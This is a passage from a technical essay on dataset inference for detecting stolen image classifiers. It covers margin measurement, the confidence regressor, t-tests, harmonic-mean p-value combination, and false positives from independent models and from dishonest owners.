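MinGD usually gave worse results than Blind Walk, although it uses more information. With ten examples from CIFAR-10, the p-value for a network of a different design trained on the owner's data was 10⁻⁴ with MinGD and 10⁻¹⁰ with Blind Walk. For a fine-tuned copy, the values were 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻²⁷. MinGD did better than Blind Walk on CIFAR-100 against copies made by querying the owner's model. For one kind of copy, it reduced the number of examples needed from 40 to 20.

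Maini and colleagues conjecture that the distance to the nearest boundary is the wrong thing to measure, and they expect the average distance to reflect the model's confidence better. Networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly, often imperceptibly, so that the model gives a wrong answer. Even training images can be altered this way. The boundary may therefore be far from a training image in most directions but very close in a few, at what Maini and colleagues call "small pits". MinGD searches for these pits and so measures the worst case, while Blind Walk samples directions at random and estimates the average case. The conjecture is consistent with Mickisch and colleagues' finding that the nearest boundary was equally close to training and test images.

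*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) explains how the two distances are related. If the boundary is nearly flat around a picture, the distance to it in a random direction is roughly √d times the nearest distance, where d is the number of values in the picture. For a CIFAR-10 image √d is about 55, which is why a tiny adversarial change can flip a label that random noise barely affects. If the boundary were equally flat around every picture, the average distance would be a fixed multiple of the nearest one, and Blind Walk would give the same information as MinGD, with added noise. The conjecture therefore requires the boundary's flatness to vary between pictures. The formula closely fitted several advanced networks, which leaves less room for this explanation, although small departures from flatness could still carry the signal.

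Choquette-Choo and colleagues provide more direct evidence against the conjecture. They compared the two kinds of distance for membership inference on networks trained on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images. Random noise worked better with fewer than 300 queries per example. With many queries, the search for the nearest boundary located it more precisely, and this worst-case distance was better evidence of membership than random noise.

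MinGD may therefore have done badly because its search was poor. Maini and colleagues mention numerical instability in gradient methods as another possible cause. Such searches can fail often. According to *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023), earlier attacks using HopSkipJump failed to find the best boundary point for more than half of the examples. Still, the networks that Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested were heavily overfitted and had trained on the examples directly, whereas dataset inference must also recognise copies that were never trained on them. Testing both methods on such copies with accurate searches would help settle the question.

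### What else affects the margin

A clear new photograph of a large crack may lie far from the boundary because the model has learned from hundreds of similar ones. It can easily have a larger margin than a blurred photograph from the training set. *XposedMIA* (2026), a distance-based membership attack, allows for cases where examples outside the training set lie further from the boundary. It uses a small set of examples with known membership to decide whether to treat a long or a short distance as a sign of training.

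Another way to deal with easy examples is to compare the model with a reference model trained on other data. If both are confident about a photograph, the model's confidence is not evidence that it was trained on that photograph. *Boundary-targeted Membership Inference Attacks on Safety Classifiers* (2026) applies this reasoning to models that classify content as safe or unsafe. The paper predicts that the most informative examples lie near the boundary between the two classes, where a reference model should not be confident and any confidence in the tested model probably comes from memorisation.

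Mislabelled training examples cause the opposite problem. Suppose an engineer labelled a photograph of corrosion as "crack". A model that memorised the error may predict "crack" only for images very close to the photograph, so the measured distance is short. Yet the prediction is strong evidence of training, because a model not trained on the photograph would probably predict "corrosion". If the suspect model predicts "corrosion", Choquette-Choo and colleagues set the distance to zero, because the prediction already differs from the recorded label. Either way, the photograph lowers the suspect set's average distance and makes a copy harder to detect.

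The same rule makes the margin depend partly on ordinary accuracy. An overfitted model misclassifies more fresh examples than training examples, so more of the fresh ones get a distance of zero. On CIFAR-100, Choquette-Choo and colleagues correctly judged membership 83.5% of the time by treating every misclassified image as one the model had not trained on. Measuring distances raised this only to 88.0%. The model was an extreme case, as its accuracy was 67 percentage points higher on training images than on fresh ones.

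If a photograph in the comparison set also appears in the owner's training data, a copied model should place it as far from the boundary as the rest of the suspect set. When such duplicates make up a fifth of the comparison set, the expected difference between the average margins shrinks by a fifth, and the owner needs about 1.6 times as many examples to detect it equally often. This error favours the accused. An unusually easy suspect set works against the accused, because even an independent model will then have larger margins on the owner's photographs.

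Some membership attacks try to remove these influences from each example separately. A baseline attack in *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning* (2026) moves an example towards a fixed reference point and records how far it goes before the label changes, which takes fewer queries than searching for the nearest boundary. It then compares this distance with the distances for the same example on reference models trained without it. The 2023 relative-distance attack instead compares each example with neighbouring points. The original form of dataset inference does not correct for these influences in each example. It relies on the suspect set and the comparison set having the same mix of easy, hard and mislabelled pictures, so that the influences cancel when the owner subtracts one average from the other.

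## From margins to a verdict

The owner now has thirty distances for each photograph and needs a single verdict, but doesn't know which distances best reveal training. A plain average would mostly reflect the ℓ₁ distances, which are much larger than the others because they add up changes over thousands of pixel values. Maini and colleagues instead use a confidence regressor, which learns how to weigh the distances from the owner's own model, the only one whose training data the owner knows.

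### Training the confidence regressor

The machine-parts company starts by measuring margins on its own model, for photographs from the suspect set and from the comparison set. It knows which of them the model trained on, so it can attach a label b to each list of thirty distances: −1 for the suspect set and +1 for the comparison set. The regressor is a two-layer network with a tanh activation, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. It turns each list into one score, g, and its training loss for a photograph is

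−b·g

Training reduces this loss, which lowers scores for the suspect set and raises them for the comparison set. A low score therefore means that a photograph looks like training data, although the name "confidence" suggests the opposite.

If the company uses equal numbers from each set, the average loss is minus half the difference between the mean comparison score and the mean suspect score. That difference is the effect size, Δμ, which Maini and colleagues report for every suspect model. So the regressor learns the weighting of the distances that makes Δμ as large as possible on the owner's own model.

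The company then has to assume that the same weighting works on the rival's model. A network of another design may have boundaries farther from every photograph, and the regressor would then give low scores to both sets. This mismatch shrinks the difference between the means, so the company is more likely to miss a copy than to accuse an honest rival. In their blog post, Maini and colleagues suggest training the regressor on several kinds of copy to make it more robust.

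Testing the regressor on the photographs it learned from would be riskier. A blurred photograph that lies near the boundary in the company's model probably lies near it in any good model. A regressor that learned to recognise individual photographs by such patterns could separate the two sets even on an honest rival's model. The company should therefore train the regressor on some photographs and run the test on others. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Maini and colleagues found that the regressor also worked on examples outside its training data.

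### The t-test

The company next queries the rival's model with equal numbers of photographs from the two sets, measures the distances in the same way and passes them through the regressor. The null hypothesis is that the model's mean score is no higher on the comparison set than on the suspect set. (The blog post and *DI Slides* reverse the direction because their high scores represent large margins.) The test is one-sided, so only a higher mean score on the comparison set can count against the rival.

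A two-sample t-test compares the difference between the means with the difference that chance would usually produce. With n photographs from each set, and a standard deviation of s among the scores within each set, the statistic is

t = Δμ / (s·√(2/n))

Suppose the company tests ten photographs from each set. The mean scores are 0.3 for the comparison set and −0.2 for the suspect set, and s is 0.5. Then t is 2.24, and the p-value is about 0.019. The company could make a claim at the 5% level but not at the 1% level. If the means and s stayed the same with twenty photographs from each set, t would rise to 3.16 and the p-value would fall to about 0.0015.

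### Combining a hundred tests

The result depends on which ten photographs the company happens to pick. Maini and colleagues therefore ran each test 100 times on randomly sampled data and combined the p-values with the harmonic mean, which is the number of tests divided by the sum of the reciprocals:

H = 100 / (1/p₁ + 1/p₂ + … + 1/p₁₀₀)

Very small p-values dominate the harmonic mean because their reciprocals are very large. If 99 tests give a p-value of 0.5 and one gives 0.000001, the harmonic mean is about 0.0001.

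*The harmonic mean p-value for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2019) proposes the method as an alternative to the Bonferroni correction in fields such as genetics. The Bonferroni correction multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, which controls false positives but misses many real effects. The harmonic mean is never larger than the Bonferroni value, so it detects more of them.

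Without adjustment, it also produces more false positives than the nominal level allows. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Sub-uniformity of harmonic mean p-values*, prove that this happens at every significance level, even when the tests are independent. Their simplest argument compares the harmonic mean with Simes's combination rule, which multiplies the smallest of n p-values by n, the second smallest by n/2, the third by n/3 and so on, then takes the lowest result. For independent tests of a true null hypothesis, the Simes value falls below 5% exactly 5% of the time. The harmonic mean is never larger than the Simes value and is often smaller, so it falls below 5% more than 5% of the time.

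The size of the correction depends on how the tests are related. *Combining p-values via averaging* (2012) gives a multiplier that works for any kind of dependence, e·ln K for K tests, or about 12.5 for 100 tests. Independent tests need a smaller correction, which *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence* (Chen and colleagues, 2020) finds becomes negligible as the significance level approaches zero. *Generalized mean p-values for combining dependent tests* (Wilson, 2020) calculates thresholds that formally assume independence but tolerate some dependence. Chen and colleagues describe the worst-case correction as generally very conservative and recommend the Simes rule or the Cauchy combination method instead.

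Maini and colleagues chose the harmonic mean because they did not know how their tests depended on one another, but they mention no multiplier. A multiplier would make no practical difference to a combined value of 10⁻¹⁰, but it could change the verdict near the cut-off. With the worst-case correction, the harmonic mean has to be below 0.0008 to support a claim at the 1% level.

### Whether ten examples means ten in all

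The 2021 results for "ten examples" come from these 100 repetitions, which drew their data with replacement. Each repetition probably took a fresh ten from the owner's whole dataset. If so, the combined p-value for CIFAR-10 depends on 1,000 draws from 50,000 training images, or about 990 different images. An owner who did the same in a real dispute would reveal about 990 private examples. The owner would also send about 600,000 queries, since Blind Walk needs roughly 300 per example and the test would use as many comparison images as private ones.

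The other reading is that the owner picks ten examples once and each repetition resamples those ten. That would keep the rest of the data private. But resampling with replacement produces duplicates, and the t-test would count each duplicate as separate evidence. The individual p-values would then be too small, and no rule for combining them could reliably correct this.

An owner with only ten examples to spare can run only one test, and its p-value will often be much larger than the harmonic mean of 100 p-values. For example, if a copy's gap between the sets is 74% of the ordinary variation between examples, a test on ten examples reaches the 5% level about half the time. The harmonic mean of 100 such tests would typically be around 0.3%, because it mainly reflects the few smallest p-values. This may partly explain why real networks seemed to need so many fewer examples than the toy classifier.

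If an owner is willing to reveal 1,000 examples, a single t-test on all of them would be simpler and stronger than combining p-values from smaller tests. The t-statistic grows with the square root of the number of examples, so it would be about ten times as large with 1,000 examples as with ten.

### The rule in the language-model paper

In their 2024 paper on language models, Maini and colleagues also repeated the test, this time with ten random ways of splitting the data between training the scoring model and running the t-test. The splits overlapped, so the ten p-values were dependent. They combined them with a different formula:

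1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p₁₀)

No factor is greater than 1, so the product cannot exceed its smallest factor, which is 1 minus the largest p-value. The combined value is therefore at least the largest single p-value, so one unconvincing split defeats the claim. The table applies both rules to invented p-values.

| Ten p-values | Harmonic mean | 2024 rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.096 |
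| Nine of 0.5, one of 0.0001 | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Nine of 0.0001, one of 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.201 |

This rule needs no correction for dependence between the p-values. The combined value can fall below a given level only if all ten p-values do, and the probability that each one does so by chance is at most that level. The rule also makes the paper's significance level of 0.1 stricter than it looks. If the ten splits give equal p-values, each has to be about 0.01 or lower.

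The same caution weakens one of the paper's checks, however. To look for false positives, Maini and colleagues compared pairs of text sets that the models had not trained on, and got combined p-values above 0.5 in every case. Ten ordinary p-values averaging 0.5 would combine to almost 1, so the combined value can exceed 0.5 even if some of the individual splits gave false positives.

### Results when the rival took the data

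In the simplest case for the 2021 method, a rival trains a new model directly on the owner's dataset. The table gives the Blind Walk results with ten examples for this case and for the owner's own model. Maini and colleagues give the p-values only as powers of ten. SVHN is a collection of house-number digits cropped from Google Street View images.

| Dataset | Suspect model | Δμ | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
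| CIFAR-10 | Owner's own model | 1.82 | 10⁻⁴² |
| CIFAR-10 | Different design, same data | 1.40 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | Owner's own model | 1.97 | 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| CIFAR-100 | Different design, same data | 1.47 | 10⁻¹⁴ |
| SVHN | Owner's own model | 0.95 | 10⁻⁸ |
| SVHN | Different design, same data | 0.45 | 10⁻² |
| ImageNet | Wide ResNet-50-2 (as the owner's model) | 1.87 | 10⁻³⁴ |
| ImageNet | Inception V3 | 1.09 | 10⁻⁵ |
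| ImageNet | AlexNet | 0.79 | 10⁻³ |

The rows for the owner's model are a best case because the regressor learned from that model. The other rows show how much of the signal carries over to a network that shares only the training data. About three quarters of the effect size remains on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On SVHN, less than half remains, and the p-value of about 10⁻² could fail to be significant at the 5% level after the worst-case correction for the harmonic mean.

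For ImageNet, Maini and colleagues used three separately pre-trained networks and treated one, Wide ResNet-50-2, as the owner's. The test flagged the other two, Inception V3 and AlexNet, even though their designs are quite different. (The paper's text gives p-values below 10⁻⁴ for both, which fits only Inception V3.) These results are evidence that the method works on a dataset far larger than the others. But the ImageNet results include no network trained on other data, so they cannot rule out that any good classifier would treat these training and validation images differently.

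The smallest p-values should not be taken literally. A t-test on ten examples per set gives a p-value of 10⁻⁴² only if t is about 800. With a Δμ of 1.82, the scores within each set would have to vary by only about 0.005. Probably not all 100 draws were this uniform, but a few such draws would be enough to make the harmonic mean this small.

Suppose nearly every score is close to −1 or 1. (All the reported effect sizes lie between −2 and 2, as they would if scores were confined to the range from −1 to 1.) An average Δμ of 1.82 then means that about one example in 22 is at the wrong end. About 40% of draws would contain no such example. Scores within each set would barely vary in those draws, so their p-values could be almost arbitrarily small. A draw with one misplaced example would give a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The harmonic mean of the p-values would therefore depend mostly on the draws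 with no misplaced examples.

The t-test also assumes that the scores follow a bell curve, or that there are enough of them for their averages to follow one. Ten scores bunched at two extremes satisfy neither condition. A permutation test avoids this assumption by measuring how often a random division of the twenty examples would separate them at least as well as the real one. There are 184,756 ways to divide twenty examples into two groups of ten, so the p-value can't be lower than about 5 × 10⁻⁶, which is still strong evidence of a difference. The gap between p-values of 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻⁴² comes from the assumed curve and the combination rule, so the effect size is a better guide to how strongly a model separates the two sets.

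### A model trained on part of the data

A rival may mix some of the owner's data with its own. The formal definition covers this case, since the owner only has to show that some part of its private knowledge went into the model. Maini and colleagues tested this case on SVHN, which has a training set, a test set and a set of "extra" images. The owner held the training set, and the rival trained on the extra images plus a fraction of the owner's. The owner then ran the test with ten examples.

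For comparison, the table's last column shows the expected effect size if training raised margins only for the images the rival used and the owner drew its ten examples at random from the whole training set. These values lie on a straight line between the measured values for no overlap and full overlap.

| Share of the owner's data used | Measured Δμ | p-value | Δμ expected on a straight line |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
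| 0 | −0.17 | 0.31 | −0.17 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.0079 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | 0.0058 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.58 | 0.0025 | 0.35 |
| 1.0 | 0.57 | 0.0035 | 0.57 |

The test did not flag the model with no overlap, and it flagged the other four at the 1% level. With the worst-case correction for the harmonic mean, none of the four would reach the 1% level, and only the models with overlap shares of 0.7 and 1.0 would reach 5%. When the owner revealed 50 examples, the p-value was about 10⁻³ for every model with some overlap.

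Maini and colleagues conclude that the effect size increases with the overlap, but nearly all of the increase comes between overlaps of 0 and 0.3. If the larger margins were limited to the copied images, a model trained on 30% of the data should have been much harder to detect than one trained on all of it.

One explanation is that learning from some of the owner's images also raises the margins of the others, because they resemble each other more than they resemble the test images. The test would then partly detect that the model had learned from this kind of data, regardless of which images it was trained on. This would help an owner whose data had been used only in part, but it could falsely implicate an honest rival whose data came from the same kind of source. A simpler possibility is that the owner's ten examples came only from the images that the rival had used. That would also explain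 why the effect size stayed roughly level, but a real owner would not know which images to pick.

The experiment does not show what happens when less than 30% of the owner's examples are in the training data. If the straight line continued, the gap for a share λ would be λ times its full size, and the owner would need about 1/λ² times as many examples to detect it. That is about 11 times as many at 30% and 10,000 times as many at 1%. The test might therefore miss a rival who mixed in a small sample of the owner's photographs, even though it easily detects copying of the whole dataset.

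### From a small p-value to a claim about training

Suppose the test on the rival's model gives a p-value of 0.001. The machine-parts company can then conclude that the model treats the two sets of photographs differently, in the direction that training would produce, and by more than random sampling would easily explain. The test does not show what caused the difference.

The 2024 paper describes its null hypothesis as the suspect dataset not having been used for training, but its formula compares two mean scores. The two statements are equivalent only if nothing except training can make the means differ in the tested direction. To accuse the rival of training on its data, the company needs several further premises.

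Some of them concern the company's own conduct. It must choose its photographs at random, fix the significance level and the regressor before it sees the results, and report every test it runs. A company that tests 100 honest rivals at the 1% level should expect to flag one of them.

The photographs must also be independent. If the company photographed one cracked bearing from twenty angles, a model that happens to classify this bearing easily will have large margins on all twenty pictures. The t-test would count this one piece of luck as twenty independent results, making the p-value too small.

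Interpreting the result also depends on where the data was available. If the company had also posted its photographs on a public website, the rival could have obtained them there and trained its model on them. The test result would then not show that the rival took the photographs from the company or copied the company's model.

The most demanding premise is that the two sets are exchangeable, meaning that they differ only in whether the suspect model trained on them. In their 2024 paper, Maini and colleagues explicitly require that both sets come from the same distribution and that the comparison set be strictly private, so that none of it leaks into the training data. If the suspect set contained easier photographs than the comparison set, the test could falsely indicate that the model had trained on them, and testing more photographs would only make that false result look more certain.

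One way to check for such a difference is to run the full procedure on models known to be independent. In a footnote to the 2021 paper, Maini and colleagues say that their independent model serves as a contrast to make the effect clearer, and that the method's confidence would be beyond doubt without it. But when Szyller split CIFAR-10's training images in half and tested whether a network trained on one half had used the other, ten examples gave a Δμ of 1.14 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁸.

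## Independent models trained on similar data

The network in that experiment is like one that an honest rival of the machine-parts company would train on its own photographs of the same kinds of parts. Such rivals are probably common. Szyller gives the example of two firms that buy data from one vendor, which generates a separate synthetic dataset for each client from the same distribution. Two firms in the same narrow field may also have similar data without sharing a supplier.

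Methods that trace copies of a model define "independent" more loosely than dataset inference does. *LiteGuard* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) counts a network as independent even if it was trained on the same dataset as the protected model, as long as it was trained from scratch with a different design or random starting point. But neither approach should flag a rival's model trained on similar data that the rival collected itself.

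### The control in the 2021 paper

In their main experiments, Maini and colleagues tested an independent model, which they described as an honest model trained on its own private dataset. Neither Blind Walk nor MinGD flagged it. Blind Walk with ten examples gave effect sizes of −0.40 on CIFAR-10 (p = 0.675) and −1.79 on CIFAR-100 (p = 1), while MinGD gave 0.10 and −0.24.

On CIFAR-10, the comparison set was the dataset's 10,000 test images. Szyller points out that the independent model had been trained on those same images. The confidence regressor was also trained on them, so the experiment probably made the method look better than it is.

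Training on the comparison set tends to raise the control's margins there, which is the opposite of the pattern that counts against a suspect. A model that had seen neither set should have an effect size near zero. On CIFAR-100, the control's effect size is −1.79, almost as far below zero as the owner's own model is above it (1.97). This is roughly what a copy would score if the two sets were swapped. A real rival's model would get this protection only if it had trained on the same photographs that the owner picked for comparison.

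One control in the 2021 paper seems free of this flaw, though it covers only one model and one dataset. In the SVHN experiment on partly copied data, the test did not flag the model with no overlap. If the comparison images came from SVHN's test set, as seems likely, this model was trained on neither set.

### Splitting the training images in half

Szyller built a fairer control by randomly dividing CIFAR-10's training images into two halves of 25,000. The owner trains a network on the first half, and the rival trains one on the second. The regressor learns from the margins of the owner's network on the first half and on the test images. The owner then tests the rival's network, using the first half as the suspect set and the test images as the comparison set. The rival's network has seen neither set.

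The experiment used the 2021 paper's code and network designs and changed only how the data was split. The table gives averages over five runs, with ten examples per test, for CIFAR-10 and a similar split of CIFAR-100.

| Dataset | Network | Trained on | Accuracy | Δμ | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | Owner's | First half | 87% | 1.62 | 10⁻¹⁸ |
| CIFAR-10 | Rival's | Second half | 87% | 1.14 | 10⁻⁸ |
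| CIFAR-10 | Control as in 2021 | Test images | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | Owner's | First half | 65% | 1.80 | 10⁻³⁰ |
| CIFAR-100 | Rival's | Second half | 66% | 0.32 | 10⁻² |
| CIFAR-100 | Control as in 2021 | Test images | 51% | −0.37 | 0.67 |

On CIFAR-10, the honest rival's network shows 70% of the effect found in the owner's own network. A cut-off high enough to avoid flagging the rival might well miss copies trained on the outputs of the owner's model, all of which had an effect size of 1.05 or less with Blind Walk in the 2021 experiments on CIFAR-10. This comparison is rough because the two sets of experiments differ in how much data the owner had.

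The p-values for the rival's network fell further as the owner revealed more examples, up to 100, making the false accusation look more certain. This is what would happen if the network really did treat the two sets differently. The false positives in the toy classifier, by contrast, came from testing too few examples, and revealing more removes them.

The CIFAR-100 result is weaker. If the p-value of about 10⁻² is a harmonic mean, as in the original procedure, it would not be significant after the worst-case correction. The effect size varied by only about 0.03 between runs, so an unlucky split of the training images is not a good explanation for the result. However, all five runs used the same 10,000 test images, so any peculiarity of those images would affect every run.

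Szyller tried two changes to the regressor. The first widened the regressor's set of unseen examples by adding 10,000 images from the rival's half, in case it had learned quirks of the test images. The rival's effect size on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.83, but the p-value was about 10⁻¹¹. The second change replaced the two-layer regressor with a four-layer one, in case the original was too simple, and gave an effect size of 0.84 and a p-value of about 10⁻⁷. Both changes also reduced the owner's effect size to about 1.3, so the rival's was still almost two thirds as large.

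A better regressor may not help much, because even a poor one scores both sets by the same rule. If the sets are exchangeable and the regressor did not learn from the tested examples, the effect size on the rival's network should be near zero even when the scores are uninformative.

### An argument from generalisation bounds

Szyller also offers a theoretical reason to expect false positives in neural networks. It starts from a generalisation bound, a result that limits how differently a network can perform on its training data and on fresh data from the same source. The margin here is the score gap, not the distance to the boundary. For a chosen cut-off γ, the bound concerns the share of examples whose margin is γ or less. With high probability, this share differs between training and fresh examples by no more than a constant times

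ε = √[(B²·d²·h·ln(dh)·P·R + ln(dm/δ)) / (γ²m)]

Here m is the number of training examples, B is the maximum length of an input, d is the number of layers, h is the width of the widest layer and δ is the probability that the bound fails. P and R depend on the weights. A layer's stretch factor is the most it can stretch its input, and P is the product of the squared stretch factors of all the layers. R is the sum, over the layers, of each layer's sum of squared weights divided by its squared stretch factor.

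The paper concludes that a network's margins should be similar on its training set and on any other dataset from the same source. Theorem 3.4 compares two networks of the same design, trained on different datasets from one source. With probability at least one half, their expected margins on any example differ by at most ε.

In the proof, both networks are copies of one common network with small random changes to the weights. The changes are small enough that, for each network, no score moves by more than ε/4 with probability at least 1/√2, so this holds for both networks with probability at least 1/√2 × 1/√2, or one half. A margin is the difference between two scores, so it then moves by at most ε/2 in each network, and the two networks' margins differ by at most ε.

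Szyller concludes from this that dataset inference gives false positives with probability at least one half, reasoning that it works by distinguishing the margins of two models. But the test compares one model's margins on two sets of photographs. If the rival's network gave every photograph the same margin as the owner's, the two networks would have the same effect size. The test would then accuse the rival only if that effect size were large, which Theorem 3.4 does not imply.

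The first part of the argument implies the opposite. If a network's margins are similar on its training data and on fresh data, the effect size should be near zero for the owner's network and any network that resembles it. The test would then flag no network, not even a copy. In the split experiment, however, the test on the owner's network gave a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁸.

The bound is also far too loose to tightly constrain real networks. Consider a small network with three layers of 1,000 units each, inputs of length at most 1, and layers that never stretch their inputs. With γ = 1, R = 30 and 25,000 training images, ε is about 9, but two shares cannot differ by more than 1. Even if the constant in front of ε were only 1, the network would need more than two million images before ε fell below 1.

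The proof's description of training is also doubtful. Networks trained from different random starting points usually end up with very different weights, even when they agree on most predictions. The proof assumes that both networks are close to a common network and sets the size of the random changes so that the margins come out within ε.

Szyller stated the paper's linear results more cautiously in revision. An early version claimed to prove high false positives "in the same setting" as the 2021 paper. The abstract published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2023 reads "in a subspace of the same setting". Szyller thanks the 2021 authors for their feedback but does not describe it.

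In their proof for the toy classifier, Maini and colleagues assume that an independent model's margins have the same distribution on the suspect set and the comparison set. This follows if the two sets are exchangeable. Suppose the machine-parts company has twenty photographs from one source and picks ten at random for its suspect set. It trains its model on those ten, among others, and keeps the other ten for comparison. The rival's network was trained on none of the twenty, so it does not depend on how the company divided them. A valid test at the 5% level would then flag the rival about 5% of the time. If the rival's own photographs are very similar to the company's, its margins may be larger, but this should be true on both sets.

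Similar training data is therefore not enough to cause false positives. Something else must have gone wrong in the split experiment.

### What else could explain the false positives

Szyller attributes the result to the shared distribution and does not test other causes, so the explanations below are inferences.

The most likely explanation is that CIFAR-10's test images differ from its training images. The experiment divided the training set at random, so its two halves are exchangeable, but the comparison set was the separate test set. If the test images were slightly harder, or if the code cropped or scaled them differently, any good network could have smaller margins on them.

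In the toy classifier, even a small difference of this kind can produce a false gap. If the signal vector u has length 1, an independent classifier trained on 50,000 photographs gives fresh photographs an average margin of 50,000. If cracks and corrosion are 1.8% fainter in the comparison photographs, the average margin of those photographs drops by 900, as much as the gap that training on the suspect set would have produced. The false gap grows with the size of the rival's training set, but the gap from training does not.

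The 2021 control weakly supports this explanation. If the sets were exchangeable, training on one or the other should give roughly opposite effect sizes. On CIFAR-100 the effect sizes were nearly opposite. On CIFAR-10 they were 1.82 and −0.40, as if something had raised both, and CIFAR-10 is also where the test gave the strongest false evidence against the independently trained rival model. However, the split experiment on CIFAR-100 does not fit the pattern, because its control had an effect size of only −0.37, against 1.80 for the owner's network. The controls also trained on fewer images than the owners' networks.

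Near-duplicates are another possible explanation. If an image in the owner's half has a near-copy in the rival's half, the rival's network has in effect trained on it. But a test image could also have a near-copy in the rival's half, so duplicates matter only if they are more common within the training set than between the training and test sets. If a near-copy raised an image's score as much as the image itself would, the share of the owner's images with a near-copy would have to exceed the share of test images with one by about 70 percentage points to explain the CIFAR-10 result, and by 18 points for CIFAR-100. Duplicates may contribute, but they are unlikely to explain the CIFAR-10 result.

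The regressor could also be at fault if the owner tested it on the images it was trained on, since it might then recognise individual images by their margins, even in the rival's network. This is the only way the similarity described by Theorem 3.4 could lead to false accusations. However, a larger regressor can memorise more, and the rival's effect size fell when Szyller used one. That is evidence against this explanation, but not strong evidence, because the larger regressor also used dropout, which discourages memorisation.

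A further experiment could separate these causes. It would split the training images into three parts, train the owner's network on one and the rival's on another, and use the held-out third part as the comparison set. If the false positives disappeared, the cause would be the test images or their preparation; if not, it would be something else in the procedure.

Szyller concludes that dataset inference is suitable only for owners whose data has a unique distribution. A unique distribution doesn't by itself prevent false accusations, because the owner still needs comparison examples that are unusual in the same way. If the comparison set is exchangeable with the owner's data, a rival who trained independently on similar data is safe.

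Similar training data doesn't cause false positives by itself, but it can when the comparison set is poor. Suppose the machine-parts company and its rival both photograph parts on steel workbenches under fluorescent light, and the company takes its comparison photographs from a public archive. The company's photographs look more like the rival's training data than the archive's do, so the rival's network will probably be more confident about them, and the company could wrongly accuse the rival of copying. A rival that had trained on archive photographs might escape suspicion.

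### Owners who make false claims

An owner might also create a difference between the two sets on purpose. In *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023), Liu, Zhang, Szyller and colleagues studied dishonest owners who want to claim an innocent rival's model. They surveyed 16 watermarking and fingerprinting schemes, including dataset inference, and tested false claims against six of them.

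In this setting, a judge decides the dispute. The owner must register its model, evidence and regressor with a trusted timestamp before the rival's model exists, so the owner can't adapt the evidence to that model. But the owner can slightly alter its photographs to move them further from the decision boundary in its own network, then register the altered versions as its training data. Such changes often have a similar effect on other networks that do the same task. The rival's independently trained network then also places the altered photographs further from its decision boundary than the unaltered comparison set.

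Liu and colleagues express effect sizes as percentages. The table compares the highest value for independent models in an honest test, the lowest value for fine-tuned copies, and the value for a false claim. As far as the researchers could tell, the accused network in each false claim differed from the owner's in both design and training data.

| Images | Independent models, honest test (highest) | Fine-tuned copies (lowest) | Innocent model, false claim |
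| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 72.8% | 100% |
| Ten classes from ImageNet | 76.5% | 62.6% | 100% |
| CelebA (faces) | 20.0% | 8.2% | 99.9% |

The accused model in the last row was Amazon's Rekognition, a commercial image-analysis service. With unaltered photographs, the test gave it an effect size of 0.0%, so an honest owner would not have accused Amazon. The altered photographs differed from the originals by at most 16 brightness levels per pixel, and their content remained clear. On CIFAR-10, false claims succeeded even when the owner's network was less accurate (75%) than the accused one (86.3%).

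The first two columns also show a problem for honest owners. In all three rows, at least one independent model scored higher than the weakest fine-tuned copy, so no cut-off could have separated the two groups completely. Liu and colleagues attribute the independent models' high scores to the false positives in the split experiment. Because the research teams overlap, this is not a fully separate confirmation. The results also don't establish whether similar data or a poor comparison set caused the high scores.

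Other ways of fingerprinting models have the same weakness. *FIT-Print* (2025) found in tests that three of them were vulnerable to false claims, and proposed a fingerprint designed to resist such claims. Dataset inference can't be redesigned as freely, because its evidence has to be the owner's training data.

To prevent false claims, Liu and colleagues consider letting the judge choose the evidence, or requiring a cryptographic proof that the owner followed the procedure correctly. Neither defence would help with dataset inference, because a dishonest owner can alter the training data before the procedure begins. The rival could instead train its network to resist small changes to its inputs. In a test on CIFAR-10 against a different type of evidence, this made false claims much less effective but lowered the network's accuracy from 86.3% to 83.1%. It would also put the burden of defence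 on the innocent party.

A more promising defence is for the judge to train several independent models and run the owner's test on them. If the test also flags those models, the judge can reject the claim. This check would also protect rivals from honest mistakes. In the split experiment, the judge would have found that the test flags networks that were never trained on the owner's images, even without knowing why.

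To run this check, the judge needs suitable training data and must limit how many claims an owner can bring, because a dishonest owner could learn from repeated attempts how to make evidence that doesn't implicate the judge's models. The check also depends on the timestamp, because an owner who can prepare evidence after the rival's model appears can tailor it to implicate that model but not the judge's. As of their 2023 paper, Liu and colleagues knew of no existing model that anyone had registered in this way.

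## Copies that were fine-tuned or made robust

A rival who has taken the machine-parts company's model is unlikely to sell it unchanged. The rival can train the copy further to suit its own customers or to disguise where the model came from. Every training step changes the weights, which hold the evidence that the model was trained on the company's photographs.

### Dilution in the toy classifier

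Suppose the owner of the toy classifier trained it on m photographs, and the rival continues with n new ones from the same source, correctly labelled. Each new photograph adds its own signed noise to the noise weights, and nothing removes what the owner's photographs put there:

w₂ = (sum of y·x₂ over the owner's m photographs) + (sum of y·x₂ over the n new ones)

The margin of an owner's photograph still includes the photograph's noise multiplied by itself, which has mean Dσ². The signal term grows from m‖u‖² to (m + n)‖u‖² for every photograph, so it cancels in the comparison. The expected gap between the suspect set and the comparison set is therefore still Dσ².

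However, each photograph's noise now meets m + n random contributions instead of m, so the standard deviation of the margins rises from σ²√(mD) to σ²√((m + n)D). Relative to this variation, the gap is

Dσ² / (σ²√((m + n)D)) = √(D/(m + n))

Before the fine-tuning it was √(D/m), so it has shrunk by a factor of √(m/(m + n)). It halves only when n = 3m. The table applies this to the earlier example, with D = 900 and m = 50,000. The last column shows how many examples the owner must reveal to catch 99% of copies with false positives fixed at 1%.

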